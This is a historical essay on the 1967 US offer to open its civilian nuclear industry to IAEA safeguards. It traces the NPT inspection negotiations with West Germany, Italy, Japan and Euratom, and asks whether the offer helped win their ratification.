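# The US voluntary offer to place civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards

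## Nuclear inspections and the complaint of unequal treatment

In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those with direct national security significance. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body that promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that it stays civilian. No treaty required the United States to accept these inspections. Governments were then negotiating the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise never to acquire them and would accept inspections as proof. Some of the most industrialised of these countries objected that the countries with nuclear weapons would face no inspections. Johnson made his offer in response to that complaint, and it became a binding agreement in 1980.

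The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and must open all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA checks, usually called safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

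### How safeguards work

Uranium and plutonium can be used in both power stations and bombs. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily. Most power reactors need a somewhat higher share, which enrichment plants provide. The same process, carried further, produces uranium fit for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as it runs, and a reprocessing plant can extract it chemically from the used fuel. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use this plutonium as fuel in later power stations, but it can also be used in a bomb. The Yankee power station at Rowe, Massachusetts, small by today's standards, made about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to the IAEA's *More Experience in Safeguards*. For planning, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the amount that might suffice for one nuclear explosive.

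Inspectors look for diversion, which VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, defines as the use of nuclear material under a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose that the agreement prohibits. Under the NPT, that purpose is the manufacture of nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Material can be diverted without leaving the building. The IAEA does not have to show that anyone is making a bomb, since its task includes detecting diversion "for purposes unknown".

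The method starts with bookkeeping, which the IAEA (1985) laid out in a booklet on its work at different kinds of plant. The operator divides the site into areas and measures whatever nuclear material crosses their boundaries. Matter does not vanish, so at the end of each period the books should agree with the stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

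Additions include plutonium produced in the reactor, and removals include uranium burnt in it. The state reports these figures to the IAEA, which keeps parallel accounts, audits the plant's records and takes its own measurements. Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. Seals are meant to reveal tampering, but a broken seal proves nothing by itself, so the inspectors go back and measure what was behind it. For planning purposes, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with less than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

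Inspecting a light-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, mostly involves counting fuel assemblies, the long bundles of rods that stay intact from the time they arrive until they leave. Inspectors check the fresh assemblies, put a seal on the shield above the reactor vessel and point cameras at the pond where spent fuel cools. Every twelve to eighteen months the operator opens the vessel and replaces between a fifth and a third of the fuel, and the inspectors verify the whole inventory before the vessel is closed again. A thief would need a large, heavy cask to carry off spent fuel, and the cameras would record it. Inspectors also look for the Cerenkov light that real spent fuel gives off in water, in case someone has replaced an assembly with a dummy. In the mid-1980s this work usually took 14 to 16 inspector-days a year. *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors*, published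 by the Spanish industry body Foro Nuclear, describes visits of four to six hours by inspectors carrying up to 15 kilograms of instruments.

A fuel fabrication plant is harder to inspect. Uranium arrives as a solid compound in large cylinders and becomes powder, then pellets, rods and finished assemblies. Several hundred tonnes may be on site at once, much of it loose and easily accessible to staff. Because measurements are imprecise, the recorded and measured stocks never quite match, and inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. At least once a year, the operator stops production for a few days, cleans out the process lines and tags every container. The inspectors then weigh and sample the material at random. The IAEA estimated that this work takes 70 to 80 inspector-days a year at a typical plant and 150 to 200 at a large one. Plants that handle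 plutonium or highly enriched uranium could need up to 600.

### One rule for some states

The first American draft of the treaty, from August 1965, applied the same safeguards provision to every party. Each would "cooperate in facilitating" IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities, which was a weak commitment. Bunn (2006), who led the American side in informal talks with the Soviet delegation on this article, recounts the negotiations in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*. By 1967 the negotiators were working towards a firm duty for the non-nuclear-weapon states alone. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed it that year, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

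The industrial countries were complaining about the burden of safeguards on commercial plants and who would carry it. There is a respectable argument for the asymmetry, but it does not answer that complaint. Safeguards verify a promise not to make weapons, and the nuclear-weapon states were making no such promise. Accounting for all the plutonium at an American power station would not show whether the United States is building bombs, since it builds them elsewhere, as the treaty allows. In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), von Baeckmann, an IAEA adviser, conceded that inspections in those states make no direct contribution to non-proliferation.

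Soviet policy made equal treatment impossible. Willrich (1966), in *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, noted that the Soviet Union had actively supported IAEA safeguards since 1963 while placing none of its own civil activities under them. Moscow wanted inspectors in West Germany above all, but refused them even at its own peaceful facilities. Bunn reports this refusal without explaining it. The most likely explanation is the Soviet position in wider disarmament talks, where Moscow had for years answered American demands for outside inspection by calling it espionage. When the United States opened the Yankee reactor to inspection in 1964, the chief Soviet disarmament delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, would say only that "we are very sensitive about controls", as TIME's *Rowe's Reactor* reported. The Soviet Union would therefore not have joined a treaty that required inspection of every party's civil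 industry. Any inspection in the nuclear-weapon states would have to be voluntary, with each state deciding for itself.

### The industrial objections

Von Baeckmann writes, without naming countries, that the industrialised states worried about extra cost, industrial espionage and a weaker position against the nuclear industries of the nuclear-weapon states. An IAEA account of the negotiations identifies West Germany, Japan and Italy. All three had already had to accept doing without nuclear weapons, which the account calls the "discrimination of abstinence". They insisted that if their civil plants were open to inspection, those of the nuclear-weapon states should be too.

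The complaint about cost and interference was stronger for some plants than for others. A utility with one reactor could expect an inspector every few weeks at most, while a fuel manufacturer faced halted production lines, extra measurements and outside checks of its records. In 1967 nobody could say how burdensome this would be in practice, because the IAEA had little experience with anything but reactors, most of them tiny. Who would pay was also unsettled. Willrich reports that the IAEA had so far paid to administer safeguards, and that its Board of Governors, the body of member states that runs it, kept arguing over whether that should continue.

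Inspections raised fears of espionage because an inspector drawing up a material balance needs the plant's design information, its operating records and access to the process, much of which a competitor would like to have. Von Baeckmann adds that companies also worried about the confidentiality of their contracts. The inspectors were international civil servants, but West Germany and Italy disliked the prospect of Soviet nationals in their plants. In April 1965 there were eleven inspectors, one each from Argentina, the United States, Hungary, Burma, Pakistan, Britain, Japan, Australia, Yugoslavia, Sweden and the Soviet Union, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of hearings in the US Congress. A state could reject an inspector, and the IAEA's rules barred the agency from sharing what it learned with anyone except its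 Board and staff who needed the information. The penalty for an inspector who disclosed information was dismissal, but that would do little for a firm that had already lost a process secret. A State Department witness told the same hearings that many IAEA members had been seriously concerned about commercial spying.

Even a modest inspection cost or a small risk of leaks would put a West German or Japanese exporter at a competitive disadvantage if its American rival faced neither. This was the only grievance that Washington could address on its own, by accepting the same inspections at home. However, doing so would not make inspections cheaper for a West German firm or reduce its risk of leaks.

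It is hard to judge how far the objection to inspections was really about protecting industry. Bunn writes that West German and Italian doubts about the treaty included whether to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. A government with that doubt has reason to talk about trade secrets instead. Still, the worry about spying was common enough inside the IAEA that it cannot have been only a pretext.

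### Euratom's separate interest

West Germany and Italy also belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), along with France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom's own inspectors already checked nuclear plants in the member states. The members without nuclear weapons, supported by the European Commission, demanded that the IAEA accept Euratom's safeguards as equal to its own and not inspect their plants. Euratom wanted to keep its role as inspector, and IAEA inspection would also have divided the Community, because France was exempt as a nuclear-weapon state and its five partners were not. The US offer to open American plants to the IAEA did not address these concerns.

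The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France. Euratom refused to accept them, and its members could not agree on an alternative. Belgium and the Netherlands supported the treaty, West Germany and Italy were doubtful, and France under de Gaulle took no part. The deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested a compromise modelled on company accounting. Euratom's inspectors would act as the firm's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA's as outside auditors who periodically checked their work. Some Euratom experts were interested and others opposed it. With no agreement likely, the United States left the inspection article out of its 1966 draft.

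### American reactors already open to inspection

By then, the United States had been letting IAEA inspectors into a few of its reactors for several years. The first arrangement, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1962), took effect on 1 June 1962 and covered four US Atomic Energy Commission reactors. Its stated purpose was to give the IAEA a "field laboratory". The IAEA had adopted its first safeguards rules only the year before and needed somewhere to practise applying them.

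The United States promised not to use the four reactors, or the plutonium they made, to further any military purpose. Military-sponsored research could continue if it was basic or peaceful and the results were open to publication. The United States could also send safeguarded material to an uninspected plant for processing if it put an equal amount under safeguards in exchange or stayed within set limits. Each side paid its own expenses, and the IAEA needed American consent to publish anything it learned. Safeguards covered three of the reactors for two years and the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor for one.

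The United States made a more serious commitment in 1964, when it agreed to place the Yankee station, a commercial plant owned by a group of New England utilities, under IAEA safeguards. The American delegate Adrian Fisher announced the arrangement at the Geneva disarmament conference. He called it permanent "whether or not other states reciprocate", though TIME took its main purpose to be drawing the Soviet Union into accepting inspection. But the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1964) set a five-year term and allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice. In other respects the arrangement was stricter than the 1962 agreement. Inspectors could arrive at Yankee unannounced, and the IAEA's Board could call on the United States to correct a breach. Willrich considered it a full safeguards agreement and the 1962 one closer to a training exercise.

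| Reactor | Thermal power (megawatts) | Under IAEA safeguards | Inspections reported by May 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven Graphite, New York | 20 | from 1962 | 7 |
| Brookhaven Medical, New York | 3 | from 1962 | 5 |
| Experimental Boiling Water, Illinois | 40 | from 1962, for one year | 3 |
| Piqua, Ohio | 45.5 | from 1962 | 5 |
| Yankee, Massachusetts | 600 | from 1964 | 3 |

Two of the three inspections at Yankee were unannounced. For the latest, a single Argentinian inspector turned up at the plant one morning. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the Joint Committee that the United States had opened the reactors to help the IAEA develop its system and to show that safeguards were "both reasonable and effective". By then the offer had achieved little as an example to others. An official from the commission, asked which other countries had volunteered reactors,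 said that none had, and the IAEA had made no inspections behind the Iron Curtain. Representative William Bates said he liked "a little quid pro quo".

In August and September 1967 the programme moved beyond reactors, when a team of IAEA inspectors stayed at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant at West Valley, New York, while it reprocessed spent fuel from Yankee. *International Inspections in the U. S* (Downing, 1968) gives the number of inspectors as ten, while the IAEA counted eleven. This was the IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant. To a West German or Japanese manufacturer, the American list still had an obvious gap, because it held four reactors and, for a few weeks, one reprocessing plant, but no American factory that made reactor fuel for sale.

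## The 1967 offer and the bargaining over inspections

The plan to open the whole American civil nuclear industry, not just a few reactors, came from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in February 1967, ten months before Johnson announced it. ACDA led the treaty negotiations for the US. In 1968 the White House asked each department and agency to write a history of its work under Johnson, and ACDA's staff wrote a long classified one, since declassified. They worked from ACDA's own files, not other agencies' archives, so the history describes the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission mainly from ACDA's point of view.

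### Where the offer came from

At the end of January 1967 the United States showed Canada, Britain and the Euratom countries a draft inspection article under which every non-nuclear-weapon state would accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. A West German ambassador replied that it would be better to leave safeguards out of the treaty. On 8 February Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that there must be no discrimination against his country in peaceful nuclear development. William Foster, ACDA's director, tried to calm the fear of industrial espionage by pointing to the host country's right to reject inspectors and saying that the United States had had no problem with the reactors it had opened voluntarily.

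Thirteen days after that remark, on 21 February, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) proposed that the United States offer to put its own peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. It made the proposal to the cabinet-level officials who advised the president on arms control. ACDA agreed that inspecting only the non-nuclear countries would be discriminatory, and it wanted to make inspection easier for them to accept.

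Washington could have avoided the problem by dropping inspections from the treaty. The Soviet Union was willing to sign without them, as its chief negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, had repeated to Foster that same month. ACDA knew that safeguards would make the treaty much harder to negotiate but thought them worth the difficulty. The administration also needed Senate approval, and Senator John Pastore, a leading member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without safeguards. Adrian Fisher, ACDA's deputy director, took the idea of an American offer to the committee, which received it warmly. Pastore and Representative Chet Holifield both agreed to it.

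The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose own plants and licensees the IAEA would inspect, helped to sound out Congress. In early March, Fisher's *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* enclosed a draft that Rusk could send to the president. It described talks with congressional leaders "in concert with the AEC" and a favourable first reaction. The commission's objections that week were to a separate proposal, Rusk's plan to let the IAEA verify Euratom's inspections. The draft recommended the offer as a way to ease allied fears that safeguards would hinder civil programmes and expose firms to spying. This overstated the benefit, since inspecting American plants would equalise those burdens without reducing them.

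### A private promise with conditions

The allies heard about the offer in stages. In late February, Canadian officials had already made the same complaint about commercial disadvantage and hinted that American and British acceptance of safeguards might satisfy them. On 17 March, Fisher told the West German ambassador in Washington that the United States would consider opening "a broad range" of its activities if Bonn thought this useful and the treaty contained an effective inspection article.

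Washington then asked Britain to join in. When the British asked what the offer would cover, the Americans said on 23 March that they meant to exclude things only for military and security reasons, with one further exception. Uranium enrichment plants would stay closed to inspectors, because inspections might spread knowledge of how they worked. The Americans did not think the two countries' plants would overload the IAEA. That was optimistic, since Foster had told Roshchin the same month that the agency had only twelve inspectors.

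Rusk set out the terms in a letter to Brandt on 17 April, and sent a similar one to the Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani. The United States was prepared to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities if this would help get an effective inspection article into the treaty. It would announce the offer after the American and Soviet negotiators had presented a draft containing such an article. The offer would take effect when safeguards applied to the non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. On 14 April, Fisher had told a West German delegation that the United States would not accept safeguards unless they also applied to those states.

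On 20 April Foster described the plan to the NATO allies' ambassadors in the North Atlantic Council as an answer to the charge of discrimination. Lord Chalfont said that Britain would make the same offer. Two weeks earlier, Foster had told the council that the Soviet Union was completely obstinate in refusing safeguards on its own territory, while the United States would find them no hardship. In March he had told the West German science minister that inspecting the Yankee reactor took two men two days.

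Washington had reason to doubt that such concessions would persuade Bonn to accept the treaty. On 8 April the State Department's intelligence staff concluded that West Germany might now be deliberately trying to kill the treaty, if it could avoid most of the blame. They had no direct evidence of such a decision and inferred it from Bonn's recent behaviour. If that was Bonn's aim, the offer would have removed one respectable reason for refusing the treaty without ending the refusal.

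### September and October: what the allies wanted in return

The conditions in Rusk's letter kept the offer private, probably for longer than he had expected. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they co-chaired, but left the inspection article blank.

A week later Roshchin proposed text to fill the gap. Non-nuclear-weapon states would accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", and could negotiate the details with the IAEA "individually or together with other States". The second phrase was a concession to Euratom, which the Soviet Union would not name. Foster had told Roshchin in August that some concession was necessary because Euratom legally owned all the fissionable material for peaceful use in its member countries, and four of its facilities were closed even to officials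 of the host state unless Euratom agreed. Inspectors might therefore have no access to the material under an article that ignored Euratom.

NATO discussed the Soviet text on 13 September. Part of ACDA's history, released by the U.S. Department of State in 2018, covers this meeting and the next four months of talks. Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador to NATO, called the Soviet text discriminatory and worse than the earlier American draft. He said the American draft at least provided for the IAEA to verify Euratom's work, and the American and British offer, still unannounced, softened it. Canada was willing to reconsider its objection to discrimination if Washington and London publicly pledged to accept inspectors, since the Soviet Union clearly would not.

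Italy was harder to satisfy. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, said in September that his country's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also worried about France, which was refusing to sign. If the treaty weakened Euratom, France might escape inspection altogether and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. The American and British offer to accept inspections at home could not remove that advantage, and on 10 October the Italian representative told NATO that the offer did not satisfy his government.

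Brandt's letter to Rusk of 13 October shows most clearly how much the offer mattered to Bonn. He wrote that West Germany had first asked for safeguards on every state, and then for a treaty rule against discrimination in peaceful uses, but had dropped both demands because of Soviet opposition. It would now settle for an arrangement in which the United States and Britain accepted inspection voluntarily and France stayed under Euratom's controls. He refused "double controls", meaning a full set of IAEA inspections on top of Euratom's. The offer had therefore become part of West Germany's minimum terms, but it could not resolve the objection to double controls. Foster had tried to use it for that purpose on 12 October, when he told the West German ambassador that Euratom would not have to accept anything more than the United States would, once America had opened its own peaceful activities.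 The argument was weak, because American plants were not also subject to inspection by a regional body.

Others in the West German government were less ready to settle than Brandt. At a cabinet defence meeting on 12 October, the science minister and the top official at the defence ministry reportedly urged Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger to sink the treaty. Brandt persuaded Kiesinger to take a more moderate line.

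### Three versions of one sentence

At the end of October the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed on principles of their own. They wanted inspections to follow nuclear material rather than facilities. Euratom would make its own agreement with the IAEA, and the IAEA would verify Euratom's safeguards. The treaty must not interrupt fuel supplies while the two organisations negotiated, or weaken Euratom's position, for instance by setting it a deadline. On 31 October NATO let the Americans resume talks with the Soviet Union, without committing any ally to the result.

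Within ten days the negotiators had agreed on almost everything except the first sentence of the article, where they disputed the placement of a few words. In the American draft of 2 November, the words "in accordance with the Statute of the IAEA and the Agency's safeguards system" described the agreement that a state would sign, but in Roshchin's version of 9 November they described the safeguards. Roshchin also dropped the word "negotiated". A third version, which the British had suggested in October, said only "IAEA safeguards".

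| Version | What a non-nuclear-weapon state would accept | Who favoured it | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2 November | Safeguards set out in an agreement that follows IAEA rules | West Germany, Belgium, Luxembourg | Soviet Union; Italy by December |
| Soviet delegation, 9 November | Safeguards that follow IAEA rules, set out in an agreement | Foster, in private | West Germany, Belgium, Luxembourg, Italy |
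| British | "IAEA safeguards", set out in an agreement | Netherlands; Japan, mildly | West Germany, Belgium, Luxembourg, Italy |

John Leddy, who ran European affairs at the State Department, argued that the change of order mattered. If the safeguards themselves had to follow IAEA rules, Euratom would have to accept the IAEA's system as it stood, with no room for an arrangement in which the IAEA checked Euratom's work. Foster disagreed and advised Rusk to accept Roshchin's version, writing that it was better for Euratom than anything Washington had told its allies it would seek. The British thought the differences were mostly about presentation. ACDA later worried about how it would look if the public learned that Britain thought the two sides "within a comma of agreement".

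Rusk sided with Leddy and told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the American text was the most he could hope to persuade the states whose signatures mattered to accept. Gromyko accused the Euratom countries of trying to evade honest verification and said that the Soviet Union did not like verification "en famille" (within the family). On 18 November Roshchin formally rejected the disputed sentence but accepted the rest of the American article.

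Rusk then asked the allies for a definite answer on all three versions. Canada, Denmark and Norway could accept any of them, but the Euratom countries could not. West Germany made matters worse with a long note on 21 November, in which it asked the United States to delay ratifying the treaty until Euratom had a satisfactory agreement. It also proposed that states refusing safeguards should not share in the treaty's rights. Fisher saw that Moscow would not accept this proposal and that it would provoke France. He also read the note as an attempt to keep IAEA inspectors out of the Euratom area entirely.

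### The speech of 2 December

Washington announced the offer in December, before all the allies had replied. Rusk's April letter had promised an announcement after the two superpowers presented an agreed inspection article, but there was still no such article. Washington had intended the offer as a reward for agreement and was now using it to secure agreement. The early announcement also met Canada's condition and gave Brandt the first part of what he had asked for in October. However, Washington lost some bargaining power, because the allies could now welcome the pledge and keep objecting to the article.

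The offer still exposed the United States to little financial or legal risk, because it would apply only "when such safeguards are applied" under the treaty. Johnson's speech gave inspectors no right to enter American plants in 1967, and the United States would have no obligation if the treaty failed. Johnson also did not say how many countries had to be under safeguards before the American promise took effect. One small state might be enough, or Washington might wait for the industrial countries whose complaint had prompted the offer.

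The words "all nuclear activities" broadened the offer the most. Previously, Washington had opened only a short list of reactors that it chose. Johnson offered to open every activity unless the United States had a security reason to close it. The offer therefore covered commercial fuel factories, the omission that had mattered most to foreign manufacturers. Taken literally, it also covered enrichment plants, although the Americans had told the British in March that they would exclude them. Johnson made no separate exception for these plants, so Washington could close them to inspection only by classing them as a security matter.

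The last clause of Johnson's offer excluded activities "with direct national security significance". The word "direct" narrowed the exception. Almost any reactor or uranium plant has an indirect bearing on national security in a country that makes nuclear weapons, so without that word the exception could have covered nearly everything in the offer. The United States would still decide which activities to exclude, and Johnson proposed no outside check on its decisions. The treaty gave non-nuclear-weapon states no similar right to withhold part of their peaceful industry.

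The administration told the press that the offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out six. This was far more than the handful that the IAEA had been visiting. The figures suggested that the exclusion was narrow for reactors, but they give little indication of how it applied to fuel fabrication.

Fred Mulley, the British minister for disarmament, made a similar offer on 4 December. The Soviet Union offered nothing, but two of the three Western nuclear-weapon states had now promised to open their civil nuclear industries to inspection. France had made no such promise, though it remained under Euratom inspection. Brandt had said in October that he could accept this combination.

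### Praise, then deadlock

Brandt called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". Giuseppe Saragat, the Italian president, welcomed it at once. On 5 December Fisher reported to Johnson that official reactions in West Germany and Italy had been very favourable. He hoped they would lead to more favourable positions on the inspection article. He also warned that without German and Italian agreement at NATO the next day, the treaty could not be finished that year.

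They did not agree. Grewe said that only the American version of 2 November seemed to leave room for an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, and that even this needed political assurances, including one that safeguards should be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory". He asked for this four days after Johnson made an offer meant to settle the point. Belgium and Luxembourg would accept only the American version. The Netherlands preferred the British one but could accept the American. Italy had reservations about all three and would support none. The deadlock continued because the Soviet Union had already rejected the American version, the only one West Germany might accept.

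By December the unresolved question was who would inspect Euratom's plants and by whose rules. The offer failed because opening American factories to inspection did not settle that question, not because the allies thought it worthless. Grewe may have renewed his demand for reciprocity because Bonn wanted a firmer commitment than a speech, or because it wanted to keep a useful grievance. The record of the meeting supports either reading.

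Still, the offer had some effect on Bonn. Kiesinger, who had complained publicly in February of "nuclear complicity" between Washington and Moscow, wrote Johnson a cordial letter welcoming it. He did not expect the Soviet Union to follow the American example, but hoped that it would at least let the IAEA verify Euratom's safeguards. He later indicated to the American ambassador that this letter superseded the note of 21 November that Fisher had found objectionable. According to the account released by the U.S. Department of State, this apparently spared Washington from answering the note. The note's withdrawal is the most concrete concession that can be connected with the speech in those weeks, though the connection is uncertain because Kiesinger was also pleased by an American change on how long the treaty would last.

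The speech also made it harder for the United States to retreat on inspections. On 5 December Philip Farley, a senior State Department official, proposed replacing the inspection article with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He thought safeguards were of marginal use, since they covered only declared facilities, and he objected that they made the treaty more discriminatory and strained relations with Germany and Italy. Henry Owen, the department's head of policy planning, favoured the same change if there was no agreement by 15 January. ACDA replied that suspicious neighbours such as Egypt and Israel needed inspections, and that giving up after so much effort would look like a defeat. It also cited Johnson's public offer to accept the treaty's inspections, which would have been hard to reconcile with abandoning them a month later.

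### The draft of 18 January 1968

The Soviet Union ended the deadlock. At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January, Roshchin confirmed with Fisher that the sentence of 2 November was the best Washington could offer, then said Moscow would accept it if the United States stated formally that the result would be IAEA safeguards. Fisher had said in November that the safeguards could not "conceivably be anything other". Washington did not want to repeat the label "IAEA safeguards", which Bonn disliked, and offered instead to declare that any agreement must enable the IAEA to provide assurance that no diversion was taking place. Fisher told Roshchin that this ruled out self-inspection by Euratom.

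The two sides settled the rest as a package. The United States agreed to include the Soviet clause on the treaty's duration but kept the right to seek changes later. Under that clause, a conference after 25 years would decide whether to extend the treaty. Roshchin checked with Moscow and agreed on the morning of 18 January. That afternoon the two governments presented separate but identical texts to the Geneva committee, this time with the inspection article filled in.

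The US embassy in Moscow thought the Soviet leaders had changed their position because they realised that delay was hurting the treaty's chances, and that a complete text would be easier to defend against demands for changes. Washington agreed, pointing to a conference of non-nuclear states due in August, where the whole subject might be reopened. It also thought Moscow saw nothing to gain from arguing further against a firm Western position. Neither the embassy nor Washington attributed the change even partly to Johnson's offer. The offer was aimed at the allies, who in January still had their objections to the other two versions.

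Most of NATO welcomed the joint draft. Italy wanted to double the number of ratifications needed before the treaty took effect, and to require that these include countries with advanced civil nuclear industries, but only West Germany showed any sympathy for the proposal. Under the new Article III, only non-nuclear-weapon states had to accept safeguards. The American and British offers remained public promises outside the text.

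## Whether the offer brought reluctant states into the treaty

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation later called the American and British offers "instrumental in gaining acceptance of the NPT by key industrialized countries". It cites public statements by West Germany, Japan and others as evidence. Those governments did praise the offers, but they also made many other demands. After signing the treaty, they took more than five years to ratify it and so become bound by it. What they waited for before ratifying is better evidence of their priorities than their praise.

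| State | Signed | Ratified | Response to the offer | What it wanted settled before ratifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | President Saragat welcomed it in 1967 | An agreement between Euratom and the IAEA |
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | Attached "decisive importance" to its fulfilment | An agreement between Euratom and the IAEA |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | "Greatly appreciates" it | Inspection terms no worse than other states' |

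### What the three governments said

West Germany issued a nineteen-paragraph declaration when it signed the treaty. The Dutch government's treaty series printed it in full, in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake de niet-verspreiding van kernwapens* (1970). In paragraph 18, which concerns the offer, the government stressed the "decisive importance" it attached to the fulfilment of the American and British promise, for the sake of equal economic and scientific opportunity. It also hoped that other nuclear-weapon states would make similar promises.

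No other statement supports the State Department's claim so strongly, but paragraph 17 weakens it. There Bonn said that it intended to ratify only after Euratom and the IAEA had concluded an agreement that satisfied paragraphs 13 to 16. Those paragraphs contain four demands:

- The IAEA must verify Euratom's own inspections without impairing Euratom's work.
- Safeguards must apply only to nuclear material, and at certain strategic points.
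- Each state must decide for itself which exported equipment requires safeguards.
- The cost of inspections must not fall unfairly on the non-nuclear-weapon states.

The American offer is not on this list. Bonn called its fulfilment decisive and yet did not make ratification depend on it.

Paragraph 18 is also about the United States keeping its promise. By November 1969 the offer was almost two years old, and the IAEA had not inspected any American plants under it. Bonn was still waiting and had reason to stress the offer's importance, so the strong wording may partly reflect doubt that Washington would deliver. The diplomatic note that Bonn sent with the declaration discussed safeguards at length and repeated the Euratom condition, but it covered the offer only by reaffirming the attached declaration. US Embassy Bonn (1969) sent the note's text to Washington two days before the signing.

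Japan's statement on signing, which Tractatenblad also prints, was warmer. The government welcomed the two offers "as a measure supplementing this Treaty" and hoped that Washington and London would implement them faithfully. In November 1967, before the offer was public, Herbert Scoville of ACDA led a team of American experts to Japan and told officials that the president was planning it and that American industry would not object. According to the ACDA history released by the U.S. Department of State, the Japanese welcomed the offer but were "not entirely satisfied", because they wanted a general review of IAEA safeguards once the treaty took effect. Their complaint came from experience, since Japan had already voluntarily placed its nuclear activities under those safeguards.

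The evidence that the offer had any effect is weakest for Italy. In April 1968, four months after Saragat's welcome, the US embassy in Rome reported that the Italians still approached the treaty like a dose of castor oil, "principle good but effect bad". Italy's amendments that spring would have guaranteed supplies of nuclear material, made review conferences automatic every five years and let states withdraw every 25 years. None concerned inspections in the United States. In July, N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *More Will Sign Soon* carried a West German official's statement that Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands would sign as soon as the European Atomic Energy Commission gave them final clearance.

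### The Euratom agreement

Washington helped the Euratom countries find a way to sign the treaty without giving up their bargaining power. The European Commission had advised its members to attach a formal reservation to the inspection article. American officials feared that other countries would copy this and the Soviet Union would reject it. In February 1968 they suggested that the Euratom countries sign and simply state that they would not ratify until Euratom had its agreement with the IAEA. On 31 July the five members without nuclear weapons agreed to do roughly that.

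Bunn argues that the delay gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom when the IAEA rewrote its inspection rules. Nearly 50 governments took part in the rewrite, which ended in March 1971 with a model for all agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the model, inspectors could require only the information they needed. They had to concentrate on the flow of nuclear material at strategic points and take account of the state's own accounting system. West Germany and Japan had both demanded checks at strategic points. The new rules reduced the burden of inspection itself, which the American offer could not do.

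Washington also addressed the fear of Soviet inspectors by telling Australia in May 1968 that any state could object to an inspector whose own country had not accepted safeguards. This right to object protected a factory's secrets more directly than inspecting an American competitor would.

The Euratom countries signed their agreement with the IAEA in Brussels on 5 April 1973. It followed the American compromise, under which the IAEA would check Euratom's inspections rather than replace them. Tsuzaki (2014), in *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion of the IAEA-EURATOM*, calls the signing "an essential precondition" for West German ratification. Tsuzaki dates the ratification to 1974, when parliament approved the treaty, but Bonn deposited the formal document in May 1975.

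The dates support this explanation. West Germany had gone more than three years without ratifying the treaty. Three months after the Brussels signing, the upper house of parliament was considering the ratification bill, and in September Brandt, by then chancellor, sent it to the lower house. The government's explanatory memorandum, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), lists some twenty results of West German diplomacy, including the American and British promises and the removal of what Bonn called the "guillotine", a provision that would have brought in IAEA inspections automatically if Euratom missed its deadline.

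The memorandum then names five gains that had been of great importance for civil nuclear energy:

- freedom of research and peaceful use
- a share in the civilian by-products of weapons work
- safeguards limited to the treaty's purpose
- checks at strategic points
- Euratom's place as a party to the IAEA agreement

The American offer is missing here too. This does not prove that ministers thought it unimportant, since they were asking parliament to approve the treaty and a promise the United States had not yet carried out would have been a weak argument. Elsewhere the memorandum quotes Johnson's words as an answer to the fear of unfair burdens. Still, in 1973 the government counted the Euratom agreement among its main reasons for ratifying, but not the offer.

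### Japan's comparison with Euratom

Japan worried more about European companies than American ones. In its 1970 statement, it said that its agreement with the IAEA must be no less favourable than those that other parties concluded "either individually or together with other states". The words "together with other states" come from the treaty, where they refer to Euratom. Japan said it would give this matter "full consideration" before taking steps to ratify.

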